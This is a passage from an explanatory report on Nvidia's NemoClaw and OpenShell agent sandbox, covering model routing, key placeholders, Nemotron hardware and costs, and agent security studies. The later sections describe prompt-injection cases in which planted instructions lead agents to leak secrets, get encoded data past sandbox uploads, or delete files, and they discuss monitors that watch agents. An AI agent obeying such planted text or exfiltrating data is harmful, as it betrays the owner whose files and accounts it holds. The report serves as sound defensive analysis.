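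1. OpenClaw sends an encrypted web request to `inference.local`. Some software libraries insist on a key, but any text will do. Nvidia's example gives "unused" as the key and "anything" as the model.
2. OpenShell intercepts the request and checks that the provider supports this type of request. It refuses anything else.
3. The privacy router removes the supplied key and most of the headers, the labeled fields that accompany a web request. For Anthropic's models, it forwards only two of the agent's headers.
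4. The router puts in the real key and the owner's choice of model, then forwards the request.
5. The provider runs the model and sends the answer back. If the answer arrives in pieces, the router tolerates pauses of up to 120 seconds between them.

The agent receives the answer but not the key.

In October, Nvidia moved most new sandboxes to a different route. It began with its own hosted models in version 0.0.132 on 9 October. Three days later, version 0.0.133 added OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Gemini and OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. Version 0.0.136 extended the change to local models, according to Nvidia's later release notes.

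Nvidia's *About Inference Routing* explains that on the new route, OpenClaw contacts the provider's real address, such as `api.anthropic.com`, and OpenShell adds the key after its policy checks. The earlier Telegram example followed this route. The OpenShell documentation calls the `inference.local` route the "privacy router", so by that definition most new installations don't use the privacy router.

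The new route fixes a weakness in the old one. In *Improvements to inference routing*, a design discussion on the OpenShell project's GitHub page, pimlock noted that `inference.local` bypassed both the policy engine and the check on which program was making the request. Any program in the sandbox could therefore use the owner's model account, though only with the configured model.

On the old route, all sandboxes on a gateway also shared one setting, and changes to it took effect within about five seconds. If an owner had one assistant for public research and another for medical letters, both using a local model, switching the first to a cloud model would also have switched the second. Since version 0.0.127, NemoClaw has warned which sandboxes such a change will affect. On the new route, each sandbox has its own setting. If NemoClaw can't confirm that setting, it stops instead of falling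 back to the shared route, which might use a different provider.

### How OpenShell chooses a destination

The shared route has three settings: a provider, a model and a time limit. The owner might set the first two like this:

```
openshell inference set --provider nvidia-prod --model nvidia/nemotron-3-nano-30b-a3b
```

From then on, a shopping list and a medical letter would both go to Nvidia's servers, or both stay on the machine if the owner chose a local provider instead. The owner has no setting to specify what counts as sensitive.

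The discussion that pimlock started in April 2026 or earlier shows that OpenShell couldn't yet route requests by content. In the "longer term", pimlock wrote, OpenShell should be able to inspect requests and send those with sensitive data to a local model. It would first need to support several providers at once. The autumn documentation still doesn't describe any routing by content.

Nvidia's launch wording is therefore misleading about sensitive context. A medical letter stays on the device only if the owner has chosen a local model for everything in that sandbox, though an owner could reasonably have expected the router to recognize the letter and keep it there. "Only when policy allows" is more accurate, provided that "policy" means the owner's choice of provider and the network rules, which control where requests can go but not which documents they can contain.

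Nvidia also said the router follows the owner's cost and privacy policy, "not the agent's". This was true of the shared route, where the router ignored the agent's choice of model. On the new route, the rules still fix the provider, but Nvidia doesn't mention replacing the model name. OpenClaw manages its own settings file after the first launch, so an agent might be able to switch to a more expensive model from the same provider.

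Nvidia's *NemoClaw Inference Options* (2026) describes an optional Model Router, which predicts how well each available model would answer a request and picks the cheapest one that is good enough. Its default list contains two Nemotron models, Nano and Super, and Nano costs half as much per input token. The owner sets a tolerance for how far the chosen model's predicted score can fall below the best one, which is 0.20 by default. If the router predicted 85% for Super and 70% for Nano, it would choose Nano, because the gap is less than 20 percentage points. At a tolerance of 0 it would always choose the model with the higher predicted score, and at 1 it would always choose the cheaper one.

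The Model Router runs on the owner's machine and apparently uses a small Qwen model to assess each request. It assesses the request's difficulty but not its sensitivity. Both default models run on Nvidia's servers, so the medical letter would go to Nvidia whichever one the router chose. An owner might be able to add a local model, but this could make privacy less predictable, because the router would send a letter to the cloud whenever it predicted that the local model would do badly.

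A safer arrangement is to run two sandboxes, one with a local model for private documents and one with a cloud model for everything else. The October change makes this easier because both sandboxes can now share a gateway. The owner still has to remember which assistant uses which model.

### A medical letter with a local and a cloud model

Suppose the owner sends a Telegram message asking the agent to summarize `letter.txt`, a hospital letter in its working folder. The model calls a tool that reads the file inside the sandbox. So far, the letter hasn't left the machine.

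OpenClaw then sends the model the full text of the letter. The text goes from the sandbox to a model server on the same computer if the model is local, or over the internet to the provider if it is a cloud model. The model writes a summary, and OpenClaw sends it to the owner through Telegram.

| Traffic | With a local model | With a cloud model |
|---|---|---|
| Letter, conversation and background files | Stay on the machine | Go to the model provider |
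| Key for the model | No cloud key needed | Goes to the provider with each request |
| Owner's message and the finished summary | Go through Telegram | Go through Telegram |
| Web searches, if the agent makes any | Search terms go to Brave or Tavily | Search terms go to Brave or Tavily, and the results also go to the model provider |
| Other permitted tools | Can send data to any allowed destination | Can send data to any allowed destination |
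| OpenShell's logs | Stay on the machine unless the owner exports them | Stay on the machine unless the owner exports them |
| NemoClaw's usage reports | Go to Nvidia unless the owner turns them off | Go to Nvidia unless the owner turns them off |

The cloud provider will probably receive the letter more than once, because OpenClaw includes the earlier conversation in each new request. If the owner then asks for a dinner recipe in the same chat, OpenClaw may send the letter again with the question. This can continue until OpenClaw compresses the conversation or the owner starts a new one.

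A local model keeps the full letter at home, but the summary still passes through Telegram's servers. For a hospital letter, the summary may be the most sensitive part. The owner could avoid Telegram by using the dashboard in a browser on the same machine. A web search can also reveal private information, for example if the agent looks up a rare disease named in the letter.

OpenShell's logs leave out the text of these exchanges, and nothing in Nvidia's release notes suggests that the usage reports include conversations. But the full letter may remain in OpenClaw's stored conversation and in any copy of the agent's home folder that NemoClaw makes before a rebuild.

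**Local addresses with remote models.** Ollama, a program for running models locally, also offers models on remote servers, with names ending in `:cloud`, such as `qwen3.5:cloud`. The agent would contact Ollama on the owner's machine, but Ollama would forward the request to a remote server. OpenShell's sandbox rules don't cover what Ollama does after it receives the request. Similarly, if the OpenShell gateway runs on a rented server, its "host" address refers to that server, not the owner's laptop, so a model running on that host is local only to the server.

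Encryption protects the letter in transit, but a cloud provider needs the readable text to run the model. The privacy router removes keys and headers but leaves names, dates and diagnoses. Its terms and the owner's account settings determine whether the provider stores the letter or trains models on it. Nvidia lists agents sending data to "unapproved model providers" as a threat and offers privacy routing and network rules as the control. These can stop the letter from reaching an unapproved provider, but an approved one still receives everything in the request.

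Nvidia's *Which Agent Stack Routes OpenClaw Inference to a Local vLLM Server* (2026) explains that avoiding cloud calls requires both a local model and a network policy that blocks outside servers. Even with a local model, if a rule lets the agent post to a website, a planted instruction could lead it to post the letter there. An owner who wants the letter to stay on the machine therefore has to do without Telegram, web search and any other tool that can send data out.

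### What the agent can see of a key

The owner supplies a key during setup by typing it or setting an environment variable, a named value that programs can read. Nvidia's *Credential Storage* explains that NemoClaw keeps the key in memory only long enough to register it with the OpenShell gateway. The owner can later list the providers that have stored keys, but the command-line tools can't display the keys.

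The agent gets a placeholder instead, such as `openshell:resolve:env:v3_TAVILY_API_KEY`. It can read this text, store it or even send it to an attacker, but Tavily would reject the text because it isn't a key.

According to Nvidia's *Providers*, OpenShell replaces a placeholder with the real key only if the request passes two checks. The network policy must allow the program and destination, and the destination must be on a list for that key. For example, the standard list for a GitHub key contains `api.github.com` and `github.com`, so OpenShell would refuse a request that included the GitHub placeholder and was addressed to `uploads.example.com`, even if the network policy allowed the agent to use that site. OpenShell also refuses requests with expired or unrecognized placeholders.

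Most services take the key in a header, where OpenShell replaces it by default. Telegram takes it in the web address, where OpenShell can also replace it. Tavily takes it in the request body, where OpenShell makes replacements only if the policy specifically allows them. For Hermes, NemoClaw also checks the running sandbox for the real search key and doesn't report the sandbox as ready if the key is there.

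For some services, OpenShell can keep a long-lived secret in the gateway and use it to obtain short-lived access tokens. The agent receives only a placeholder for the current token. For Amazon's cloud services, OpenShell signs the agent's requests itself.

These measures make keys much harder to steal, but the agent can still use them. An attacker who controlled the agent couldn't copy the owner's Anthropic key and use it elsewhere, but could run up a bill through the sandbox or use a GitHub placeholder to change any project that both the key and the policy allowed. Nvidia recommends keys with few permissions and short lifetimes where a service offers them, which would limit the damage.

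The placeholder system also has some gaps:

- OpenShell can replace placeholders only in web traffic that it can read. A database that uses another kind of connection would probably need its real password inside the sandbox.
- OpenShell doesn't alter the contents of replies. If a service repeated the key in its answer, the agent would apparently see it.
- A key that the owner pastes into the chat or leaves in a readable file is ordinary text to OpenShell. With a cloud model, it may go to the provider along with the rest of the conversation.

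### How key handling changed during 2026

Nvidia's early documentation describes much weaker protection.

| Documentation | Main storage on the host | What the sandbox received | Where the real key could go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 preview | A plain-text file or environment variables | Real keys | Any destination the agent could reach |
| May 2026 | The OpenShell gateway | Placeholders | Any permitted destination where OpenShell made replacements |
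| September and October 2026 | The OpenShell gateway, sometimes with leftovers in the old file | Placeholders | Only destinations listed for that key |

Nvidia's *Architecture*, the spring preview in the table, states that NemoClaw passed the owner's Nvidia key and the Discord, Slack and Telegram tokens into the sandbox as environment variables. A startup script then wrote the Nvidia key into a file for OpenClaw. The sandbox didn't need the Telegram token, because the program that connected to Telegram ran on the host, but Nvidia included it to support a future feature.

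However, Nvidia's *Inference Profiles*, a preview from March, states that the sandbox did not receive the raw model key. The two pages probably describe different builds of quickly changing software, so it is hard to know what a particular early user's sandbox contained.

According to a May edition of Nvidia's *Credential Storage* (2026), NemoClaw no longer wrote keys to its plain-text file, and agents saw placeholders instead. But a serious gap remained. Nvidia acknowledged in *Providers v2* that a key's list of destinations did not yet restrict where OpenShell would insert the key. An agent following a planted instruction could have put the GitHub placeholder in a request to another permitted site, and OpenShell could have replaced it with the real key. The separate list for each key closes that gap.

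Owners who upgrade from an early version may still have keys in the old file, `~/.nemoclaw/credentials.json`. NemoClaw moves the keys to the gateway when the owner next runs the setup wizard. Since version 0.0.129, it has removed only the entries it can confirm it moved, so unrecognized ones stay in plain text. This avoids deleting a key the owner needs, but owners should check whether the file still exists. Anyone who gave NemoClaw real keys in the spring should also consider replacing them, since moving a key to safer storage doesn't help if an agent has already leaked it.

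## Nemotron models and the hardware to run them

An owner who wants to keep private documents on their own computer needs a model that fits on it and can still handle the agent's tasks. At launch, Nvidia suggested two of its Nemotron models. Nemotron 3 Nano 4B runs on any machine with an Nvidia graphics chip, and the much larger Nemotron 3 Super runs on a DGX Spark or a professional workstation. Nvidia has since added more small and large models.

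### Total and active parameters

| Model | Released in 2026 | Total parameters | Active parameters | Memory for the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | March | 4 billion | 4 billion | 2 GB at 4 bits each |
| Nemotron 3 Super | March | 120 billion | 12 billion | 60 GB at 4 bits |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June | 550 billion | 55 billion | 275 GB at 4 bits |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | October | 120 billion | 12 billion | 60 GB at 4 bits |
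| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | October | 74 billion | 9 billion | 18.5 GB at 2 bits |

Parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training. Nano uses all of them for every token. The other models are mixtures of experts, a design that Nvidia's *Introducing Nemotron 3 Super* credits for much of that model's speed. Parts of these models are made up of many small networks, called experts, and a selector picks a few of them for each token. Super therefore uses only a tenth of its parameters per token, and speed depends mostly on that active number. But the next token may need different experts, so the computer has to keep all 120 billion parameters in memory.

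A 4-bit parameter takes half a byte, so 120 billion of them take 60 GB. At 16 bits, a common format for full-quality models, they would take 240 GB. Storing parameters in fewer bits, called quantization, rounds them more coarsely and usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. According to the *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Super Technical Report*, Nvidia did Super's main training in a 4-bit format, which should reduce the loss of accuracy.

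The 60 GB is a minimum, because the files also contain scaling factors and the computer needs room for the conversation, the operating system and OpenClaw.

Super VL can read images as well as text. Nvidia says it roughly matches the company's largest reasoning models at a fifth of the size (Dotson, 2026, *Nvidia expands Nemotron LLM family with hyper-efficient models for agentic systems*). Bolt, a smaller model based on Super VL, fits into 24 GB of memory, and Nvidia also planned a 4 GB version for small devices. On 1 December, Nvidia announced Nemotron 4 Super, due in early 2027.

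### A gaming card, a DGX Spark and a DGX Station

| Machine | Memory | Price | Super at 4 bits | Ultra at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeForce RTX 5090 gaming card | 32 GB | $1,999 at its 2025 launch | Too big | Too big |
| DGX Spark, smaller version | 64 GB | $4,999 | Probably too big | Too big |
| DGX Spark, standard version | 128 GB | $6,995 | Fits | Too big for one machine |
| DGX Station | 748 GB, of which 252 GB is on the graphics chip | $94,930 | Fits | Fits, but partly in slower memory |

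The Spark prices come from Funk (2026), *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases*, and the Station price comes from an August shop listing reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia’s GB300-powered DGX Station desktop tower listed for nearly $100,000 online*. The standard Spark originally cost $3,999. Nvidia raised the price to $4,699 in February, blaming memory supply (*2/23/2026 Price Change Announcement*, 2026), and the Spark now costs 75% more than its original price. Fortune (2026) reports that the same shortage added $300 to the price of a MacBook Pro in one week in June. Gaming cards have probably gone up too.

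The 64 GB Spark is a poor choice for Super because the model's parameters would leave at most 4 GB of memory for everything else. Linking two of them would cost $9,998, about $3,000 more than one standard Spark. Four standard Sparks, the most an owner can combine according to Constellation Research, would have enough memory for Ultra and cost $27,980.

Nvidia's own hardware requirements look far higher. Its model card for Super lists a minimum of eight H100 data-center chips with 80 GB each, or 640 GB in all (Nvidia, 2026). That probably allows for 16-bit parameters, long documents and many users at once. Ultra needs 1,100 GB at 16 bits, and Nvidia (2026) specifies 16 H100s or eight newer chips to run it. Most people who use Ultra will rent it from a cloud company.

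A model on a home computer can usually generate text only as fast as the computer can read the active parameters from memory. For Super, that is about 6 GB per token. The Spark can read 273 GB a second, so it could generate at most about 45 tokens a second if it produced them one at a time. A model of the same size without experts would have to read all 60 GB per token, which would limit it to fewer than five tokens a second. These are calculated limits, and real speeds are normally lower. Super can partly get around the limit by drafting several tokens at once, then checking them.

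An agent may write 5,000 tokens of reasoning before it acts, which would take almost two minutes at 45 tokens a second, even though that is faster than anyone reads. The RTX 5090 reads its memory more than six times as fast as the Spark, so it is the better machine for any model that fits in its memory, such as Bolt. *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* reports around 183 tokens a second for Ultra and describes the model as much faster than its competitors but not in the top tier for performance.

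### PinchBench scores

PinchBench tests how well a model works inside OpenClaw. Its maker, Kilo, sells a hosted version of OpenClaw. The first edition had 23 tasks, such as sorting email and managing files, and combined automatic checks with grades from a language model.

Nvidia's launch post gives Super a score of 85.6% and calls it the top open model in its class. Kilo ran Super on its own service and also found it was the best model with downloadable weights then. The lead was tiny, since the much larger Kimi K2.5 scored 84.8%, according to *Open-Source Speed Demon*, and each of the 23 tasks counts for more than four percentage points. On a broader index of 10 benchmarks, Super scored 36, behind the similarly sized Qwen3.5-122B at 42.

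Kilo's *Best Models for OpenClaw*, a ranking that seems to date from about June, has newer results:

| Model | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, fast version | 93.5% | 94.5% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 92.5% | 93.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.5% | 91.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 89.9% | 90.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro preview | 83.4% | 95.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81.1% | 94.7% |

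Ultra came fifth, less than four points behind the leader, and had the smallest gap between its best and average scores. That consistency is useful in an agent that runs unattended. Super isn't among the 20 models shown. Its launch score of 85.6% would have put it tenth if that was an average, but it may have been its best result, and the table shows how much the two can differ.

The ranking probably mixes different editions of the test, since average times range from 79 seconds for Kimi K2.6 to more than four hours for another model. Kilo's *PinchBench 2.0 is here* explains that under the old scoring, an agent that did one easy task perfectly could outrank an agent that scored 94.8% on all 23. The new edition has 148 tasks and takes their number into account, so its scores aren't comparable with Super's 85.6%. Newer closed models have also come out, and WildClawBench, another OpenClaw test,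 added GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 in July.

Small models do much worse. *PinchBench · Kilo Code 出品的 OpenClaw Agent Benchmark* puts leading models at 86–92% and open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters at about 35%. Nano 4B is smaller still, and Nvidia's launch post gives no PinchBench score for it. In March, an owner with an ordinary gaming card would have faced a hard choice between a weak local model and a cloud one. Bolt may have made that choice easier, if its 2-bit parameters haven't reduced its accuracy too much.

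### LangChain's tuned harness

On 8 July, LangChain (2026) announced that Ultra had scored 0.86 on its agent tests at a cost of $4.48, while "the next closest performing model" cost $43.48. The claim that Ultra costs a tenth as much per run is based on these figures. LangChain ran the tests itself, using its own Deep Agents harness and public benchmark. It rented Ultra from a cloud service, so the result doesn't apply to a model on a home computer.

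Nvidia says LangChain's team looked through records of failed tests and then, without retraining the model, changed the harness's standing instructions, tool descriptions, and middleware, which is code that runs between the model and the tools.

An Nvidia tutorial describes one such change. A test asked for the last line of a long file, but the tool for reading files returned only the first 100 lines, and Ultra treated the 100th as the end of the file. The developers added middleware that attaches a note to any full page, with a warning that the file probably continues and the position to read from next. Ultra had failed the test on all three tries before the change, and it passed on all three afterward. Its average on the whole benchmark rose from 94 to 96 out of 127.

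The tutorial also automates this tuning. Claude Opus 4.8, a leading closed model, reads each failure and proposes a change to the harness settings for the cheaper open model. The software keeps the change only if the test passes three times in a row.

Tuning can lower costs as well as raise scores. Nebius, which rents out Ultra, points out that each retry and repeated read uses more tokens, and that a well-fitted harness avoids some of them.

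The saving is probably real for this benchmark, but the comparison favors Ultra in two ways. LangChain tuned the harness on the same public tests it used for the score, so some changes may not help with other work. Nvidia's tutorial suggests holding back some tests to check for this, but LangChain's announcement doesn't say whether the team held any back. Closed models also benefit from tuning. *Tuning Deep Agents to Work Well with Different Models* (Trivedy and Daugherty, 2026) reported gains of 10 to 20 points on another benchmark from harness settings made for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. LangChain doesn't name the $43.48 model or say whether it had such settings.

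### The cost of an agent that runs all day

Nvidia's launch post says that an owner can run a personal agent on a DGX Spark "privately and for free". There is no charge per token, but the machine and its electricity cost money. Whether the Spark saves anything depends on how much work the agent does and which cloud model it replaces. The following estimate rests on these assumptions:

- The agent does 50 tasks a day, which is Kilo's example for an always-on agent.
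- Each task costs as much as an average LangChain test. If the $4.48 run covered the 127 tests in Nvidia's tutorial, that is 3.5 cents with Ultra in the cloud and 34 cents with the more expensive model.
- The owner pays $6,995 for a standard Spark, which is worth nothing after three years.
- The Spark uses 150 watts on average, and electricity costs 18 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Option | Cost per day | Cost over three years |
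|---|---|---|
| Super on a DGX Spark | $7.04 | About $7,700 |
| Ultra in the cloud | $1.76 | About $1,930 |
| LangChain's more expensive model in the cloud | $17.12 | About $18,750 |

On these figures, the Spark costs much less than the expensive cloud model but four times as much as renting Ultra, which is also the stronger Nemotron. The Spark becomes cheaper than the expensive model at about 21 tasks a day and cheaper than Ultra at about 200. To do 200 tasks a day, it would have to run around the clock and finish one about every seven minutes. A DGX Station costs about $87 a day before electricity, so it makes financial sense only for a team that keeps it busy.

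The least certain assumption is the cost per task. Benchmark tests are often shorter than real jobs, and OpenClaw resends earlier parts of a conversation with each request, so real cloud bills could be several times higher. But cloud prices may well fall over three years, and the owner can't get back the price of the machine. Someone who already has a suitable computer would pay only for electricity, about 65 cents a day here. For most buyers, privacy is a better reason to get a Spark than saving money.

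### Weaker models and safety

A less capable model can do harm through ordinary mistakes. In the file test, Ultra's error only produced a wrong answer. If the file had listed documents to keep, and the owner had asked the agent to delete all the others, the same error could have led the agent to delete every document listed after the first page.

Limited memory could also make an agent less safe. Bolt's parameters leave only about 5 GB of a 24 GB card for the conversation and everything else. An agent with little room has to compress its conversation sooner, which makes it more likely to lose an instruction, as happened with Summer Yue's.

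The evidence on hijacking is less direct. OpenClaw's developers consider small models easier to hijack, but Shan and colleagues attacked six models, none of them a Nemotron, and skill at tasks was a poor predictor of resistance to attack. Kimi K2.5 nearly equaled Super on PinchBench but blocked only about a third as many of their attacks as Claude Opus 4.6. Super's score of 85.6% is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a planted instruction. OpenClawProBench's *A benchmark for OpenClaw agents* scores safety separately from planning and tool use, which is more helpful to someone choosing a model.

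Posting a private file to a website takes little skill, so even a weak model could do it, though it might fail at a more complicated attack. OpenShell applies the same rules to every model, so an owner running a weaker one has more reason to keep the list of permitted destinations short.

Nvidia plans to release Nemotron 3.5 Decision, a small model with 8 billion parameters, in mid-December. It can choose tools or pass a complex request to a larger model or a person, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Plans to Release Eight-Billion-Parameter Decision Model in Mid-December* (2026). Passing on complex requests might prevent some mistakes, but it would reduce privacy if the larger model is in the cloud.

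## Harm an agent can do within its permissions

OpenShell's rules control which folders an agent can open, which servers it can contact and, for many web services, which kinds of request it can make. An agent can follow all of them and still do harm, because the rules don't cover whether an allowed action is the one the owner wanted.

### The wrong attachment

Suppose an owner lets the agent send email through Gmail and asks it to send the March invoice to an accountant. The working folder also contains a list of staff salaries. The agent attaches the salary list by mistake and sends it.

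Every OpenShell check passes. The agent can read the list because it is in the working folder. The policy allows the program, the mail server, the method and the path. OpenShell doesn't check the attachment. It doesn't check the recipient either, because Gmail uses the same URL for every recipient. The log shows a permitted request to Gmail and doesn't name the file.

A harmful request can look the same whether the agent confused two file names, followed a planted instruction or used a malicious skill. *AgentKernel* (2026), which proposes an operating system for agents, describes system-call controls as "semantically blind" because a file write looks the same whether sound reasoning or a poisoned memory led to it.

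Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested a coding agent that sometimes had to upload a report to an approved service. In some runs, a planted instruction told it to send a secret there too. In a sandbox with no network access, the attacks did no observed harm. But two of eight ordinary runs failed in a small trial and 12 of 24 failed in a larger one, all because they needed an upload. The researchers then let a program outside the sandbox deliver approved requests, which made the uploads work again but also let secrets through.

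A follow-up with OpenShell as the sandbox showed the same pattern. OpenShell stopped the attacks that a separate scanner and judging model had missed, but encoded secrets got out once the outside program could deliver requests. The study used one model, and 12 of the 80 OpenShell runs had no usable result because the judging model failed. The researchers used their own delivery program, but an OpenShell rule that allows uploads to a destination without checking their contents leaves the same gap.

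### Four kinds of integrity

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, compare an agent to a compiler, the software that translates a programmer's code into machine instructions. A correct compiler preserves the meaning of the code. In the same way, a secure agent should turn a request into actions that match what the user meant. The paper calls this intent-to-execution integrity and divides it into four requirements:

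- **Tool integrity.** Each skill, plugin or script does only what it claims to do. A mail skill that secretly copies other files would violate this.
- **Instruction integrity.** Each action traces back to an instruction from the user, or to content that the user told the agent to follow, such as a recipe. An agent that attaches the salary list because a stranger's email told it to would violate this.
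- **Data flow integrity.** Sensitive data goes only where its origin allows. The system has to label the data when the agent reads it and keep the label in later conversations. Passwords from a settings file that end up in an emailed report would violate this.
- **Judgment integrity.** Irrelevant material that an attacker adds to a text doesn't change the agent's decision. An agent that reviews a scientific paper more favorably because the paper praises itself would violate this.

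The paper states the last requirement as J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d). Here q is the request, d is the data the agent must read, δ is the irrelevant addition, and J is the resulting decision.

Qu and colleagues argue that these four requirements are enough because an agent only reasons about data, constructs tool calls, and runs tools. Judgment integrity protects the reasoning. Instruction and data flow integrity protect the tool call, and tool integrity protects the tool's execution.

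However, the paper covers only failures caused by attacks. All four requirements could still hold if the agent confused two file names. The skill worked as described, the owner asked for an email, no rule barred the accountant from seeing salaries, and nobody had tampered with anything. Compiler correctness also rules out accidental errors, so the four requirements guarantee less than the comparison suggests.

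Qu and colleagues credit NemoClaw with partial tool integrity, because the sandbox limits what a malicious skill can access. The credit is only partial because the skill can still misuse whatever the sandbox allows. They find no protection for the other three:

- NemoClaw doesn't separate the owner's instructions from other text that the model reads.
- It doesn't track data between tools, so it can't know that an attachment came from the salary list.
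- It doesn't protect the model's reasoning from misleading content.

These grades come from reading the designs, not from tests. A system earned full credit only if it provably enforced a requirement, and partial credit if it had a relevant mechanism that attackers could bypass.

Two of NemoClaw's grades look harsh by that standard. Progent, a research system that applies rules to an agent's tool calls, gets partial credit for instruction integrity because a planted instruction may fail if it requires an action the rules don't allow. OpenShell's network rules can also make a planted instruction fail, as in the earlier example of the blocked upload. NemoClaw's limits on where keys can go are also a simple form of data flow control. But even with partial credit for both, NemoClaw wouldn't protect the salary list, because the list isn't a key and Gmail is an approved destination.

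### The case for limiting access anyway

A sandbox limits the damage equally well whether the cause is a mistake, a planted instruction or a malicious skill. The agent in the example can send the salary list through Gmail, but it can't upload it to a website that isn't on the allowlist. If the owner keeps the salary list out of the sandbox, the agent can't send it at all.

A sandbox also keeps enforcing its rules when an attacker fools the model. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety training and injection detectors reduce the risk but offer no deterministic guarantee, so developers should treat the agent as potentially malicious and enforce the rules outside it. The paper's design runs OpenShell's supervisor and the agent in separate, hardware-isolated virtual machines, but the paper acknowledges that this design can't establish the intent behind a permitted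 action.

Defenders can add that Nvidia never offered NemoClaw as a cure for prompt injection, and most of Nvidia's wording supports this. The launch post promised assistants that run "more safely". The Next Web's *Nvidia turns OpenClaw into an enterprise platform with NemoClaw* reports that Kari Briski described OpenShell in terms of access, as giving claws the access they need while enforcing security, network and privacy guardrails.

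Nvidia went further in other statements, saying its guardrails would give users control over their agents' behavior, but OpenShell controls only what an agent can reach. The launch announcement also quoted Peter Steinberger as saying that the partners' claws and guardrails would "let anyone create powerful, secure AI assistants". In his keynote, Jensen Huang presented OpenShell as the remedy for agents that can read sensitive information, run code and communicate with the outside world, but the email agent in the example does all three inside OpenShell.

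According to The Next Web, analysts at Futurum thought NemoClaw and OpenShell handled deployment well but warned companies not to treat them as a complete governance solution. Their summary of the design is fair and more careful than Huang's.

### The same attacks with and without NemoClaw

At least two studies have run the same attacks on OpenClaw and NemoClaw. Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, used 406 tasks and five models. They also tested SeClaw, a variant of OpenClaw with extra security checks and fewer features. These are the average rates at which attacks succeeded:

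| Type of attack | Tasks | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills and plugins | 100 | 68.0% | 64.2% | 24.8% |
| Tampering with memory or settings | 60 | 55.7% | 53.3% | 45.3% |
| Leaks of passwords and other private data | 146 | 42.6% | 42.6% | 30.5% |
| Instructions planted in documents | 100 | 53.6% | 51.6% | 45.0% |
| All | 406 | 53.5% | 51.7% | 34.9% |

NemoClaw made almost no difference overall and did not change the average rate of leaks. The model mattered much more. On NemoClaw, 20.2% of attacks succeeded with Claude Opus 4.6 and 69.7% with GPT-5.4.

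This is weaker evidence against NemoClaw than it looks. Niu and colleagues tested a March version of NemoClaw and described the protection it adds only as separate user accounts for OpenClaw's gateway and tools. They replaced Gmail and other Google services with a simulator that sent no network traffic, so in those tasks OpenShell had no outgoing connection to block. In some tasks, they also counted it as a leak when the agent showed a password to its own user, which a sandbox isn't designed to prevent.

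Li and colleagues found a larger effect in October, using each product's default settings. Besides the planting test described earlier, they tested whether malicious instructions already in an agent's files would lead to harm during a later task. The table gives the results of the second test for the three models that ran on both products:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded: OpenClaw | NemoClaw | Ordinary tasks completed: OpenClaw | NemoClaw |
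|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | 20.0% | 52.7% | 32.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.3% | 68.0% | 81.3% | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.7% | 64.7% | 78.7% | 58.0% |
| Average | 68.2% | 50.9% | 70.9% | 53.8% |

With NemoClaw, successful attacks and completed tasks both fell by about a quarter. Some of the apparent gain in safety may therefore come from the agent completing fewer tasks of any kind, including the attacker's. The results were more favorable in the planting test, where successful attacks fell by about a fifth, averaged over the same three models, while completed tasks fell only from 77.1% to 74.0%.

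NemoClaw did worse than OpenClaw on some kinds of harm. With GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, attempts to plant instructions for destructive actions succeeded 83.3% of the time. A sandbox does little to prevent such actions, because an agent allowed to tidy a folder can also delete its contents.

SeClaw allowed 10.5% of attacks in the second test, averaged over four models, but it completed 50.2% of ordinary tasks, compared with OpenClaw's 72.9%. SaFo-Lab released both SeClaw and this benchmark, so another team needs to confirm the low rate of successful attacks.

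Neither study is fully independent of Nvidia, although the results do not reflect well on its product. One member of Niu's team and two of Li's list the company as an affiliation. Singh and Srinivasa have no such affiliation, but they tested OpenShell rather than the whole NemoClaw package. Nobody appears to have published a test of NemoClaw's network rules against attacks on live services.

### Skill audits, monitors and data tracking

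Other defenses check things that OpenShell does not. Niu and colleagues estimated the effect of several of them by comparing SeClaw with OpenClaw on the attacks each defense should stop.

| Defense in SeClaw | What it checks | Change in attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Skill content audit | Dangerous code or text in a skill before use | Down 66 points |
| Skill permission audit | Whether a skill stays within its declared permissions | Down 28 points |
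| Task separation | Whether information from one task reaches another | Down 14 points |
| Leak detection | Passwords and keys in the agent's output | Down 12 points |
| Action authorization | Whether an action follows from the user's request | Down 9 points |
| Input filtering | Commands hidden in documents | Down 6 points |
| Memory audit | Tampering with stored memory | Down 1 point |

The researchers didn't switch these defenses on and off one at a time, so other differences between the two products affect the figures. The 66-point drop comes mostly from SeClaw blocking all plugins bundled with skills, including useful ones. These plugins run inside OpenClaw without going through the model, and the malicious ones succeeded every time on OpenClaw and NemoClaw.

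**Skill audits.** An audit that runs once, before installation, adds little overhead but misses a lot. Zheng and colleagues cite research in which simpler scanners, which looked only for known patterns or only at meaning, missed up to 89% of malicious skills. *SkillGuard* (2026) checks a skill's permissions before every action. For a command-line request, a small additional agent works out what the command and any scripts would do, and *SkillGuard* blocks the request if this analysis fails. This catches more than a scan of the skill's description could, but it requires extra model calls and may require the user to confirm more actions. Neither approach would stop a legitimate mail skill from sending the salary list.

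**Monitors.** A monitor could compare the attachment with the owner's request. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClawKeeper*, offer three forms of protection for OpenClaw and rate them as follows:

| Form | How it works | Safety | Running cost | Difficulty of setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Adds safety rules to the agent's instructions | Low | Medium | Low |
| Plugin | Applies fixed checks inside OpenClaw | Medium | Low | Medium |
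| Watcher | Uses a separate agent to follow the session and halt risky actions or ask a person | High | Medium | High |

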